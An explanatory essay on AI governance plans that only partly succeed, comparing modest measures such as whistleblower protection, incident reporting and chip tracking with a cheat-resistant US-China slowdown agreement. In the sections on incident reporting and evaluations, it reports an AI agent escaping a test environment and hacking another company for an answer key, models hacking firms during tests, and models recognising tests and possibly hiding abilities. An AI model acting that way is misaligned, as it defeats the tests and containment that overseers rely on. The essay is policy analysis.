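# AI governance plans that still help when only partly implemented

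## What partial implementation means and how it changes a plan's value

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists proposals that range from licensing regimes and new international research hubs to permanent pauses on development. Such proposals tend to describe a finished arrangement, in which the right countries have signed, inspectors have the access they need and violators are penalized. Governments seldom achieve all of this. They are more likely to produce a partial implementation, in which the plan has fewer participants, weaker rules, poorer checking, less enforcement, a later start or a shorter life than intended.

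Suppose ten countries negotiate a treaty to slow the development of advanced AI, but only two sign it. Their inspectors must give a month's notice before visiting a data centre, and they cannot tell what the machines were doing the week before. Knowing that this treaty is weak isn't enough to tell whether it makes the world safer, because that depends on which two countries signed, how the other eight respond, and what all ten would have done without the talks.

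*Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at practically every intellectual task. Many people who write governance plans fear that it will arrive through an *intelligence explosion*, the very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. These AI researchers would run on chips, so a developer with more compute would get a faster explosion.

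*Verification* is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Compute matters here too, because large data centres are hard to hide. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large sites that governments could declare to one another, according to notes on his 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

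### The ways a plan can fall short

Incomplete participation is the most visible shortfall, and the number of signatures is a poor measure of it. *AI 2040*, a 2026 proposal by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, calls for a US-China deal, known as Plan A, that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, reports that in the plan's figures the United States holds 80 percent of the world's compute before the deal, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent. If those are the two countries that sign in the example above, the treaty covers 88 percent of compute. If neither signs, it covers at most 12 percent. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique of the campaign group ControlAI's treaty proposal, also argues, on political grounds, that any global regime depends on a deal with China, and that the proposal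 misjudges how a one-party state would carry out its side.

A plan's rules can also end up less strict than intended. Legislators can loosen a rule on paper, say by raising the size above which a training run needs a permit, and officials can loosen it in practice. One commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method, which a lenient regulator lets through. Companies in Europe and the United States copy the method before the American agency makes any progress in its talks with the Indian one. The commenter doubts that rules on algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and trusts governments far more to control chips and chip factories. The scenario is hypothetical, but the distinction is plausible, because a rule that requires hundreds of expert judgements can fail in more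 places than one that requires counting physical objects.

Poor checking matters in proportion to what it misses. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, China hides an AI project from the other parties. The project has computing power equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip the field uses as a unit of measurement. The whole world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. Inspectors could miss the covert project completely and still track more than 99 percent of the world's computing power.

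Enforcement can fail even when a party catches a cheater. Forethought distinguishes three ways the response can fail: the other side may notice too late, lack the means to shut down the cheater's data centres quickly, or have the means but decide not to use them. It may decide not to act because the downsides of acting are immediate and certain, while the danger from the cheater is a matter of judgement. Forethought worries most about this last failure, which better inspection would do little to fix.

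A plan may be in effect for only part of the time it is needed. An agreement to prevent an intelligence explosion has to take effect before one begins. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox; if he is right, even a flawless treaty that takes effect in 2032 may be too late to prevent much. Once an agreement is in effect, a new president may withdraw from it or public support may fade. The essay *How do we govern AI well?* also argues that liability law, auditing and industry self-regulation all become less effective as AI systems become more capable, some much faster than others. If so, a plan that governments implement in full may be only partly in effect a few years later, even if every signatory still obeys it and nobody has relaxed it.

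Plans differ in which of these failures they can survive. Under a slowdown that lets data centres keep growing, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips matters little. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, the same cluster might give its owner a real strategic advantage, according to one reply in the AI Futures Project discussion. A commenter who favours dismantling thinks this danger is overstated, and puts the chance that spies would find a hidden cluster at over 70 percent. If the slowdown agreement collapsed, developers could resume the race at once, with far more compute than they had before. If countries had instead destroyed their chip factories and the machines that equip them, the same commenter guesses that it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train leading AI systems again. The slowdown therefore copes well with imperfect inspection and badly with an early end,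 while the opposite is roughly true of dismantling. Governments need to know about this difference, which calling both plans "half implemented" would hide.

### Value measured against a baseline

Let *R*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if nobody adopts the plan, and let *R*(*x*) be the risk if governments implement it to degree *x*. The plan's value at that degree is then

*V*(*x*) = *R*₀ − *R*(*x*)

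A positive value means the plan has lowered the risk, and a negative value means the world would have been safer without it. Strictly, *x* should be a list of six quantities: participation, strictness, checking, enforcement, start date and duration. Treating it as a single scale from none to full is a simplification, but it helps show how plans behave.

The baseline *R*₀ is a forecast of what would happen without the plan, which may be very different from the present. A plan can therefore have a high value even if it leaves the world more dangerous than it is today, as long as the alternative was worse. Kokotajlo's estimates are an example. He cites roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A in place, which would be an absurd risk to accept in ordinary life. But Rodriguez and Cox record that he also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current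 conditions, so a 15 percent risk would be a large improvement.

Because the baseline is a forecast, two people can agree on everything a plan does and still disagree on whether it's worth the risk. Forethought gives the example of a US-China slowdown deal whose collapse would set off a faster intelligence explosion than the one the deal postponed. The collapse could add at most one percentage point of extinction risk for someone who puts the default risk at 99 percent, but up to 90 points for someone who puts it at 10 percent and thinks compute is too scarce to sustain an intelligence explosion. A lower baseline also leaves less risk for a plan to remove, so the second person should never credit any plan with more than a 10-point gain.

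### Three shapes

How *V* changes as implementation improves matters as much as its value at full implementation. Three simple shapes cover most of the disputed cases.

In a graded plan, each step helps. A duty on AI companies to report dangerous incidents comes close to this, because if it covers only four companies out of ten, the public still learns about incidents at those four. Engineers use the term "graceful degradation" when a system keeps working, though less well, after some of its parts fail.

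A threshold plan does little until implementation is nearly complete. The usual example is a ban on building superintelligence that every capable developer honours except one, who then builds it. Pure thresholds are probably rare, since restraint by most developers may at least buy time. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese AI progress largely depends on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, and he now favours regulating in the United States first and inviting China to match it, as Rodriguez and Cox report. If he is right, an agreement that looks like a threshold would still do some good when only the United States complies, but it would do little if Chinese developers can advance on their own.

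A dipping plan does harm when it is only partly implemented. In the mechanism Forethought describes, a deal holds back improvements in AI software while data centres keep growing, and by 2033 the world has about 100 times as much compute as at the start. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it about 25 times faster, so if the parties then abandon the deal, an explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks. Keeping the deal would have avoided this. Never signing it would also have been better, because the explosion, though sooner, would have been slower and given people more time to react.

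An example using invented numbers throughout shows how the shapes affect a choice between plans. The middle columns of the table give the reduction in risk, in percentage points, at four levels of implementation. The last two columns give each plan's expected value under pessimistic and optimistic odds, which is the sum of the four reductions, each multiplied by its probability. The pessimistic odds for no, weak, half and full implementation are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The optimistic odds are 20, 20, 20 and 40 percent.

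| Plan | None | Weak | Half | Full | Expected value, pessimistic odds | Expected value, optimistic odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0 | 5 | 12 | 25 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Dipping | 0 | −5 | −10 | 50 | 1.5 | 17 |

For the graded plan under pessimistic odds, the sum is 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 25 = 6.4. The dipping plan gets 5 points from its one-in-ten chance of full success, but the two middle cases subtract 3.5, leaving 1.5. Under optimistic odds the ranking reverses completely, even though the plans are the same. Two advisers could therefore agree on every figure in the middle of the table and still recommend opposite policies because they judge the political odds differently.

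If the odds of no, weak and half implementation stay in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 while the chance of full implementation varies, the graded plan has the highest expected value only until that chance reaches about 22 percent. The threshold plan leads from there to 28 percent, and the dipping plan leads above that. The inputs are invented, and different ones would move these crossover points. For comparison, the AI Futures Project puts the probability that Plan A or something like it will happen at 5 to 20 percent.

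The example also shows that advocates of a dipping plan can raise its expected value more by reducing the harm from failure than by increasing the benefit of success, at least while failure is more likely than success. Under the pessimistic odds, a redesign that removed the dip, so that weak and half implementation did no harm, would raise the plan's expected value from 1.5 to 5. To get the same gain by improving full implementation, the designers would have to raise its benefit from 50 points to 85.

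The table overrates the ambitious plans because it assumes the same odds for all three plans, when fewer governments will usually accept a plan that requires more of them. A fair comparison would use separate probabilities for each plan. These are harder to estimate than they look, because a treaty may need approval from a legislature, then a rival government, then a later administration.

### Robust plans, modest plans and what a measure leads to

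Expected value and robustness can rank plans differently. A robust plan is better than no plan under most of the ways governments are likely to implement it. Under the optimistic odds, the dipping plan has the highest expected value of the three but makes the world worse in 40 percent of cases. The graded plan has the lowest expected value but improves matters in 80 percent of cases. A government might reasonably choose the graded plan if it can't tolerate a bad outcome, or the dipping plan if it thinks the baseline is close to hopeless.

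A modest plan is not necessarily robust. A law that requires AI developers to publish their safety policies is modest and fairly easy to pass, but most of the leading developers already publish them. If the law requires nothing more, even full implementation would leave the risk about the same. The law's value would be close to zero at every level of implementation, so failing to implement it fully would do little harm. An ambitious plan can become more robust if its designers prepare for its possible collapse. Plan A includes a provision for destroying data centres built under the deal if the deal breaks down, which is an attempt to reduce the dip in value that Forethought describes.

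The case for a weak measure often rests on what it leads to. Its *standalone value* is the good it does if nothing further follows. Its *enabling value* is the good it does by making later, stronger measures possible or more likely. Some measures have almost only enabling value. A device that lets inspectors confirm what a data centre is running reduces no risk until there is an agreement to check. It may still be among the more useful things to build, because a government that wanted an agreement quickly could not have one without it. Similarly, a duty to tell the government about large training runs stops nobody by itself, but a regulator who later wants to limit such runs will need to know who is carrying them out.

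A crude estimate of enabling value is the change in the probability of the later measure multiplied by that measure's value. If a reporting law is worth 1 point on its own and raises the chance of a 40-point treaty from 10 to 15 percent, its enabling value is 2 points and its total value is 3. The change in probability can also be negative, because legislators who have passed one AI law may feel that they have dealt with the subject, and opponents of a stronger law can point to the existing one. If the reporting law lowers the chance of the treaty from 10 to 7 percent, its enabling value is −1.2 points, and the law does slight harm overall even though it works as intended. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how much of the dispute over weak measures depends on a political effect whose size, and even direction, can't be determined from the measure itself.

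### Four positions and what divides them

People who expect AI governance to fall short of its plans have drawn four different conclusions about what to aim for.

Some favour modest measures that would help even if no other measures follow, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Others, mainly the AI Futures Project, want a US-China agreement to slow AI development that would still work despite some cheating. A third camp wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence completely, in stages; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement for this in November 2025. A fourth wants to build up the government's capacity and keep options open until it is clearer which plan is right. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, is close to this position. It compares five American proposals and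 looks for assumptions that several of them share, so that policymakers can act now and still change course later.

The slowdown and the halt are closer than they may seem. An *Executive summary* of Plan A reproduces passages in which the AI Futures Project recommends the halt to anyone who thinks a US-China deal would be stable and that building more capable AI early in the deal would add little to safety. It recommends its own plan to anyone who thinks the deal would be unstable and that the more capable systems would be safe and useful. This disagreement is partly about duration, the last of the shortfalls above, and partly technical.

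The four camps don't have to agree to make progress. Maas distinguishes strategic consensus, in which nearly everyone shares one view, from strategic coherence, in which groups with different views at least avoid undoing each other's work. He suggests that a portfolio of approaches may be better than agreement. Coherence is fairly easy if every plan is graded, because each camp's partial success then helps the others. It becomes difficult if one camp's half-finished treaty makes the world more dangerous, or if one camp's weak law uses up the political will that another was counting on.

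The camps disagree on three questions that evidence can help answer. Do weak measures grow into strong ones, or replace them? Can a partly kept agreement do more harm than no agreement, and if so, which of its features cause the harm? How much effort should go to a plan that would do a great deal of good if fully adopted, but probably won't be? The disagreement over the baseline underlies all three, because someone who expects disaster by default has less to fear from a failed treaty than someone who expects the world to get by without one.

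## The case for modest measures that help on their own

Supporters of modest measures argue first that these measures are more likely to pass. A treaty does no good until governments sign it, which they may never do. A disclosure law can take effect much sooner, and the idea already has wide support. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure, transparency and outside auditing as ideas that both the large AI developers and safety advocates back.

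In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) is puzzled that writers he admires oppose targeted AI bills when legislators introduce them. The same writers argue that near-future AI could kill thousands or even millions of people, and agree that this danger calls for targeted regulation. Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general, but he would rather take a bill that can pass than hold out for a better one.

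Uncertainty about how AI will develop is another reason to start small. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a report for European policymakers, picks twenty policy options with five possible futures in mind, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. Protection for employees who report dangerous practices would probably be useful in all five, whereas a treaty against intelligence explosions would achieve little if progress stalled.

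None of this proves that modest measures do much once they pass. The most detailed attempt to work out their effect is *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Dickens, 2026). Dickens favours an international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, and asks what lighter rules would achieve in the meantime.

### How a weak rule can lower risk

The direct effect of modest measures is usually small. Dickens thinks weak rules can do little about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Compulsory safety tests have a small chance of catching a catastrophic fault in time. Limits on chip exports slow AI development in other countries a little, which puts the leading companies under less pressure to hurry.

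Rules can also give governments and the public information that only AI companies have. An intelligence explosion would begin inside one of these companies, and outsiders might learn of it late. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies disclose how far they have automated AI research, so that outside experts can project the trend and governments can plan for it. Companies used to be more open than they are now. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's design, training method and data.

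A disclosure rule can make alarming information held by AI companies public sooner. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. The public learned of the first incident because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and chose to disclose it.

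Early warnings matter because governments tend to act late. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that his team has run about 100 war games. In a good number of them, though not most, the players representing the United States and China agreed to a drastic joint shutdown, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. War games are weak evidence about real governments, but if real leaders behave at all like these players, warnings that arrive a year earlier could help a great deal.

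Weak rules also create the bodies that stricter rules need. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, then rescinded the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By then, members of Congress had demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm had sued. Kokotajlo finds the episode encouraging because it shows how fast a government can change its mind, but it also shows that the government was improvising. Dickens argues that a standards body set up beforehand would settle who oversees the companies if oversight becomes compulsory, and would help later rules target the most serious risks.

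A legislator who has voted for one AI rule may find the next one easier to accept. Dickens found inconclusive evidence on whether small steps lead to larger ones, so a measure that depends entirely on this effect might not work.

### Getting information out of companies

A *whistleblower law* forbids companies to punish people who report danger. Employees often see a problem before anyone outside does, and without protection they risk their careers by reporting it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting a security vulnerability or a violation. As of November 2026, Congress had not passed the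 bill.

How much a whistleblower law protects depends on what it counts as a violation. Few federal laws deal with the dangers of advanced AI, so a statute that protected only reports of lawbreaking would leave out many of the dangers that might worry an engineer. Grassley's bill also covers a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Dickens calls whistleblower protection a free win, though he expects its effect on extinction risk to be small. It helps more indirectly, because revelations from inside a company can build support for stronger rules. Even a narrow law would protect some people. Its worst result would probably be that an employee reports a danger, wrongly believing that the law covers them, and loses their job.

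*Incident reporting* does not depend on an employee's courage to come forward. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic both happened during tests that should not have affected outside companies. A prompt report from either developer would have given the other a reason to check its own test environments, a benefit that doesn't require any new law to follow. Reports also give legislators a record of what has gone wrong, which they can use when drafting later laws.

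The quality of a reporting system depends heavily on whether companies can opt out. Lau and colleagues note that Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would create a voluntary system, while the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced the same week, would require companies that train the most capable models to report. Mostly conscientious companies will report to a voluntary system, and officials could mistake a short list of incidents for good news. Dickens ranks incident reporting below capability testing because reporting relies on luck. A disaster may happen without any earlier incidents, or nobody may notice the ones that occur.

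Companies use *published safety frameworks* to state which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Dickens points out that if the law required companies to follow their frameworks as well as publish them, companies might write frameworks too vague to bind them. The stricter law could then produce less informative documents than the publication duty discussed earlier.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would back up its publication duty with twice-yearly audits by outside firms and fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Lau and colleagues. Auditors can check whether a company kept its promises, but they can't ensure that the promises are worthwhile unless the law also says what a framework must contain. Even without those requirements, the law would help by giving a later legislature a working audit system to add them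 to. If the law is done badly, the public would still have roughly what it has today.

### What governments can find out for themselves

In a *capability evaluation*, testers try to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. The think tank IFP (2025) made fast government evaluation with a national security focus one of six priorities in its advice on the federal AI Action Plan. The United States has the beginnings of this in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to unreleased models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar agreements since 2024.

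These agreements are voluntary, and the centre is small. A spending package that Congress advanced in January 2026 allowed the centre up to $10 million for testing and standards (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), enough to buy 250 H100 chips at about $40,000 each.

A harder problem is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which Dickens regards as a predictable failure of the method. A model that recognizes a test could hide what it can do. The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this worry. Kokotajlo describes the OpenAI model as hacking another company in search of an answer key, so it had evidently recognized that it was being graded. A model would need to recognize a test to underperform on purpose, though the break-in doesn't show that this one would do so.

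If a model can hide a dangerous ability during testing, a clean result becomes less reassuring, but a positive result remains just as convincing, because a model that breaks out of its test environment has shown that it can. In an invented example, there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability 90 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 4 percent. If such models successfully hide the ability in half of the tests that would otherwise have caught it, the chance after a clean result is about 19 percent.

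Evaluations are therefore still useful for detecting danger, but much less useful for certifying safety. A rule that restricts models that fail a test keeps more of its value than one that clears models that pass. Testers can recover some of the lost information by comparing results from separate teams with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, since several independent checks are harder to fool than one. A badly run programme could do harm if officials treated a pass as proof of safety, or if companies trained their models to do well on the known tests.

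Evaluations do much to make other measures possible. For example, a law that orders developers to shut down models with certain abilities would need an accepted way to measure those abilities and people who know how to do it.

*Advance notice of large training runs* is the weakest item on the list. Dickens admits he can't see what it achieves on its own. Officials would know about a run beforehand but would have no power to delay it or attach conditions to it.

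The best reply is that governments sometimes find legal powers to act when they want them. The June export controls took two models away from the public even though no AI licensing law existed. With a few months' warning, officials could have prepared a narrower order with a firmer legal basis, or negotiated with the company. But this defence is weak, because it assumes that officials will read the notices, recognize a dangerous one and risk a lawsuit. Notice has almost no value on its own, and its value as groundwork for a law limiting training runs depends on whether such a law is at all likely, though even a poor version would impose little burden.

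### Chips and stolen models

Governments already use compute to influence AI (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024). The relevant chips are few enough to track. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that rules for chips at H100 prices would not affect phones or laptops, and that wiring together hundreds of cheaper chips is a poor substitute.

Policy lists often pair chip tracking, which lets a government know where chips are, with export controls, which are meant to keep chips out of a rival's hands. Dickens considers export controls the closest thing to a policy with no downside, because they slow foreign projects and only the chipmakers strongly object. He considers the argument that controls push other countries to build their own chip industries, but finds it too clever.

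Kokotajlo is less enthusiastic. He thinks the controls have probably made an agreement with China less likely, mainly because of smuggling. Suppose both governments eventually want a deal, but smugglers have brought so many chips into China that even the Chinese government doesn't know where they all are. China couldn't prove that it had no hidden project, and the US government would have no reason to take its word, so the deal could fail for this reason alone. He therefore tentatively advises enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

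If he is right, export controls are a dipping plan. Lax enforcement slows a rival less than strict enforcement does, and it scatters chips that nobody can count. The smuggling would also damage other plans. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Its method for finding chips outside giant data centres relies on the customer records of manufacturers such as Nvidia, and smuggling makes those records wrong.

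Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China. Some members of Congress responded by seeking stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. Stricter controls without more inspectors could increase smuggling, which is a good reason to pair the controls with the better enforcement capacity that IFP also recommended.

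Tracking chips looks safer. On its own, it does little beyond helping to expose covert projects, but it may do more than any other measure here to make other measures possible. Astral Codex Ten notes that chip suppliers already sell under something like a licensing system, and that a US-China deal would tighten it and let both countries audit it. Even incomplete tracking narrows the search for the chips it misses.

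*Security requirements* protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on suitable chips without paying to train it. Good security would keep dangerous models from criminals. It would also make a slowdown easier to agree on, because the leading company would have less reason to fear losing its lead to theft.

Present security seems to fall well short of this. In an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that security staff at major AI companies thought the Chinese government had probably already penetrated the companies and could take what it wanted. His account is second-hand, but the people he cites had little reason to exaggerate their own failure. One remedy he suggests is to limit the bandwidth of the cables leaving a data centre so severely that a file as large as a model's weights can't get out.

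Dickens doubts that such security rules count as modest measures, because requirements strict enough to stop a capable state would be very restrictive, and he thinks current methods would fail anyway. Weaker requirements still have some value because they stop less capable thieves. They are less likely to help a slowdown agreement, since the thief that matters most there may be a rival government.

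### The wishlist in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project itself recommends several of these measures. Its *AI 2040* scenario has an "incremental AI policy wishlist" of steps that the United States could take before any deal with China, including chip tracking, whistleblower protection, more government expertise and money for verification hardware. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that the two governments could check a halt today by sending people to confirm that the chips are switched off. But he says they would lose all the economic value of those chips while new, monitored data centres were built, which he thinks would take 6 to 18 months. Verification hardware that let existing data centres serve customers but not train large models would avoid most of that loss.

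The most ambitious item is a limit on research compute. Kokotajlo guesses that leading companies use about half of their compute for research and training, and he would require them to use 80 percent for serving customers and only 20 percent for research. Rodriguez and Cox include this in the wishlist, though in the interview Kokotajlo presents it as a more serious step that he hasn't thought through in detail. He expects it to slow progress by perhaps 25 or 50 percent, and to make AI services slightly cheaper because more chips would be available to run them. He expects China to catch up only a little, because it depends on American progress.

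Reducing the share of a company's compute used for research from 50 to 20 percent would cut its research compute by 60 percent. A weaker limit would still help, since a limit of 35 percent would cut research compute by 30 percent. But the rule limits only the share, so research compute would keep growing as companies built more data centres. A company that expanded its total compute two and a half times would have as much research compute as it did before the rule, though less than it would have had without the rule.

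Kokotajlo thinks the rule would be easy to enforce because inspectors would need only a rough idea of what each data centre is doing. That is plausible while research is mostly training, but less so once AI systems do the research, because a model writing code for its developer uses chips in much the same way as one writing code for a customer. Unless the rule counted internal use as research, a company could keep to the 80 percent figure while automating its laboratory.

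The wishlist also aims to narrow the gap between the models that companies use internally and those they release. A critic who rejects much of the AI Futures Project's plan welcomes this part, arguing that people outside the companies would understand AI better and share more of its benefits. But companies could comply either by holding back from using their best models internally, which would slow automated research, or by releasing those models sooner, perhaps before anyone had tested them properly. A rule meant to reduce risk would have to discourage companies from releasing models sooner to comply.

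Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the small reforms in his scenario are good but that none "seriously changes the picture", because the companies are still in a race. But he thinks good domestic rules would make a deal with China more likely, which is part of why he now wants the United States to regulate first.

### What else campaigners could do with the time

Dickens objects to working on weak rules mainly because the same effort could go to strong ones. Weak rules probably won't prevent extinction by themselves, and there may not be time to pass them first and strong ones later.

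For example, the invented reporting law from earlier was worth 3 points in all, including its effect on the chances of a 40-point treaty. A campaign that made the law 20 percentage points more likely to pass would be worth 0.6 points. The same people would do as much good by making the treaty 1.5 percentage points more likely. It's unclear whether they could, because nobody knows how to measure a campaign's effect on a treaty that no government has proposed yet. Even so, someone who thinks weak rules are good might make this comparison and decide to spend their career on something else.

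Endorsing a bill takes much less work than campaigning for it. Dickens gives the example of two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Neither was competing with a stronger bill, so organisations that mostly worked on strong measures could publish a statement in favour of them and lose almost nothing, and many did. This argument seems right for endorsements, but it doesn't justify devoting a year to a weak bill.

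The case for modest measures also fails when a weak bill displaces something stronger. Saxena reports that the Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the draft, said that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If the federal rules turned out weaker than the state ones, passing a modest national law would weaken existing protections and stop states from improving on them. Supporters of modest measures should therefore read a bill's limits on other governments as closely as its requirements for companies.

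## The case for a US-China slowdown agreement built to withstand cheating

Modest measures usually leave AI developers racing one another. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and governments have the same worry about each other. Supporters of a US-China agreement want both countries to slow down together, on terms that would hold even if each expected the other to cheat.

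*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the Americans in the story make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as the team thinks they really would. China therefore tries to thwart the United States whenever it has something to gain. This makes the story a reasonable test of whether the agreement could cope with a dishonest partner, though not with an incompetent American government.

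### How the agreement would work

In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the new president offers China a joint system of regulation. China has reason to accept, because its leaders share some of the American worries about AI and, since they are losing the race, would gain from an enforced tie. A critic quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) doubts that these reasons are enough. The critic expects China to accept equality with the United States but never a deal that confirms American superiority. Mowshowitz thinks that if the critic is right, there are probably no terms both governments could sign.

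The agreement would start with joint control over new chips. A few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and a few factories make them. The two governments would order these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they did. The governments would then locate existing chips, most of which are in large data centres, and trace the rest through sales records. Both countries would move their chips into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could see what the chips were doing.

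The monitoring equipment for this doesn't exist yet. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the first batch would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. At the start of the deal, the whole world stops training new models. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) says training resumes in the story in January 2030, assuming governments quickly become confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights. If they weren't confident, they could continue the pause.

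Companies would then train more capable models below a shared ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same time and rate. Anthropic, DeepSeek and their competitors would still build the models and sell access to them worldwide. Each country would regulate its own companies and watch how the other regulated its own, without a global regulator. Other countries would join in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth the models produced.

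The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Kokotajlo would stop there because of alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people intend. He told 80,000 Hours that a few months would not be enough to solve it, and that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve it even in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times faster than people, could solve it in a few years.

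Because nobody could be sure at first that these AI researchers were trustworthy, they would work in sealed data centres, with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that such precautions could not contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes before anyone builds one. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because researchers have solved alignment by then. If they hadn't, the pause could continue indefinitely.

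The plan doesn't go more slowly, mainly because agreements end and longer ones give a cheater more time. Alexander points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

### What each principle does alone

Kokotajlo summarizes the plan in four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible. Governments might adopt only some of these, so the plan's value when partly implemented depends on how much each principle helps on its own.

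A slowdown does little good unless people use the time well. One of the plan's authors argues that five years used well could reduce the risk far more than ten years stuck at a low level of capability. For example, today's leading models are built on the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A long pause before then would have produced a lot of safety research about systems that nobody now builds.

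The writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes a similar objection to pauses in general. He asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe, since Anthropic didn't build that model until three years later. According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replied that Plan A would move quickly to AI systems as capable as top human experts, and only then pause. This is a good answer for the full plan, but it doesn't apply to a cruder deal that freezes AI at its current level.

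Transparency alone would do more. Under what the team calls total research transparency, companies would publish their training code, their algorithms and the activity logs of their research data centres, but not customers' conversations or model weights. An evaluator at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, welcomed the idea after leading a study of how likely people are to lose control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to choose its questions in advance, and each needed an obvious connection to the risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could see and discuss them all. When METR's team could talk to more of its peers, they raised many considerations it had missed.

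If the companies had published their research, outsiders could have looked for problems that METR hadn't thought to ask about. They could also have examined a company's work to check whether it was following a safety rule. Neither benefit depends on a slowdown. METR expects a more limited system, based on outside auditors, and thinks it could still achieve a lot. Transparency is therefore close to a graded measure, at least for safety research.

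Transparency also helps rivals, because any developer can use a published training method, including developers in countries that have not signed an agreement. If the United States required transparency without an agreement on pace, its companies would give up much of their lead to competitors, who could use the published methods to go faster. The companies would also lose some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world, so they would probably fight the rule hard.

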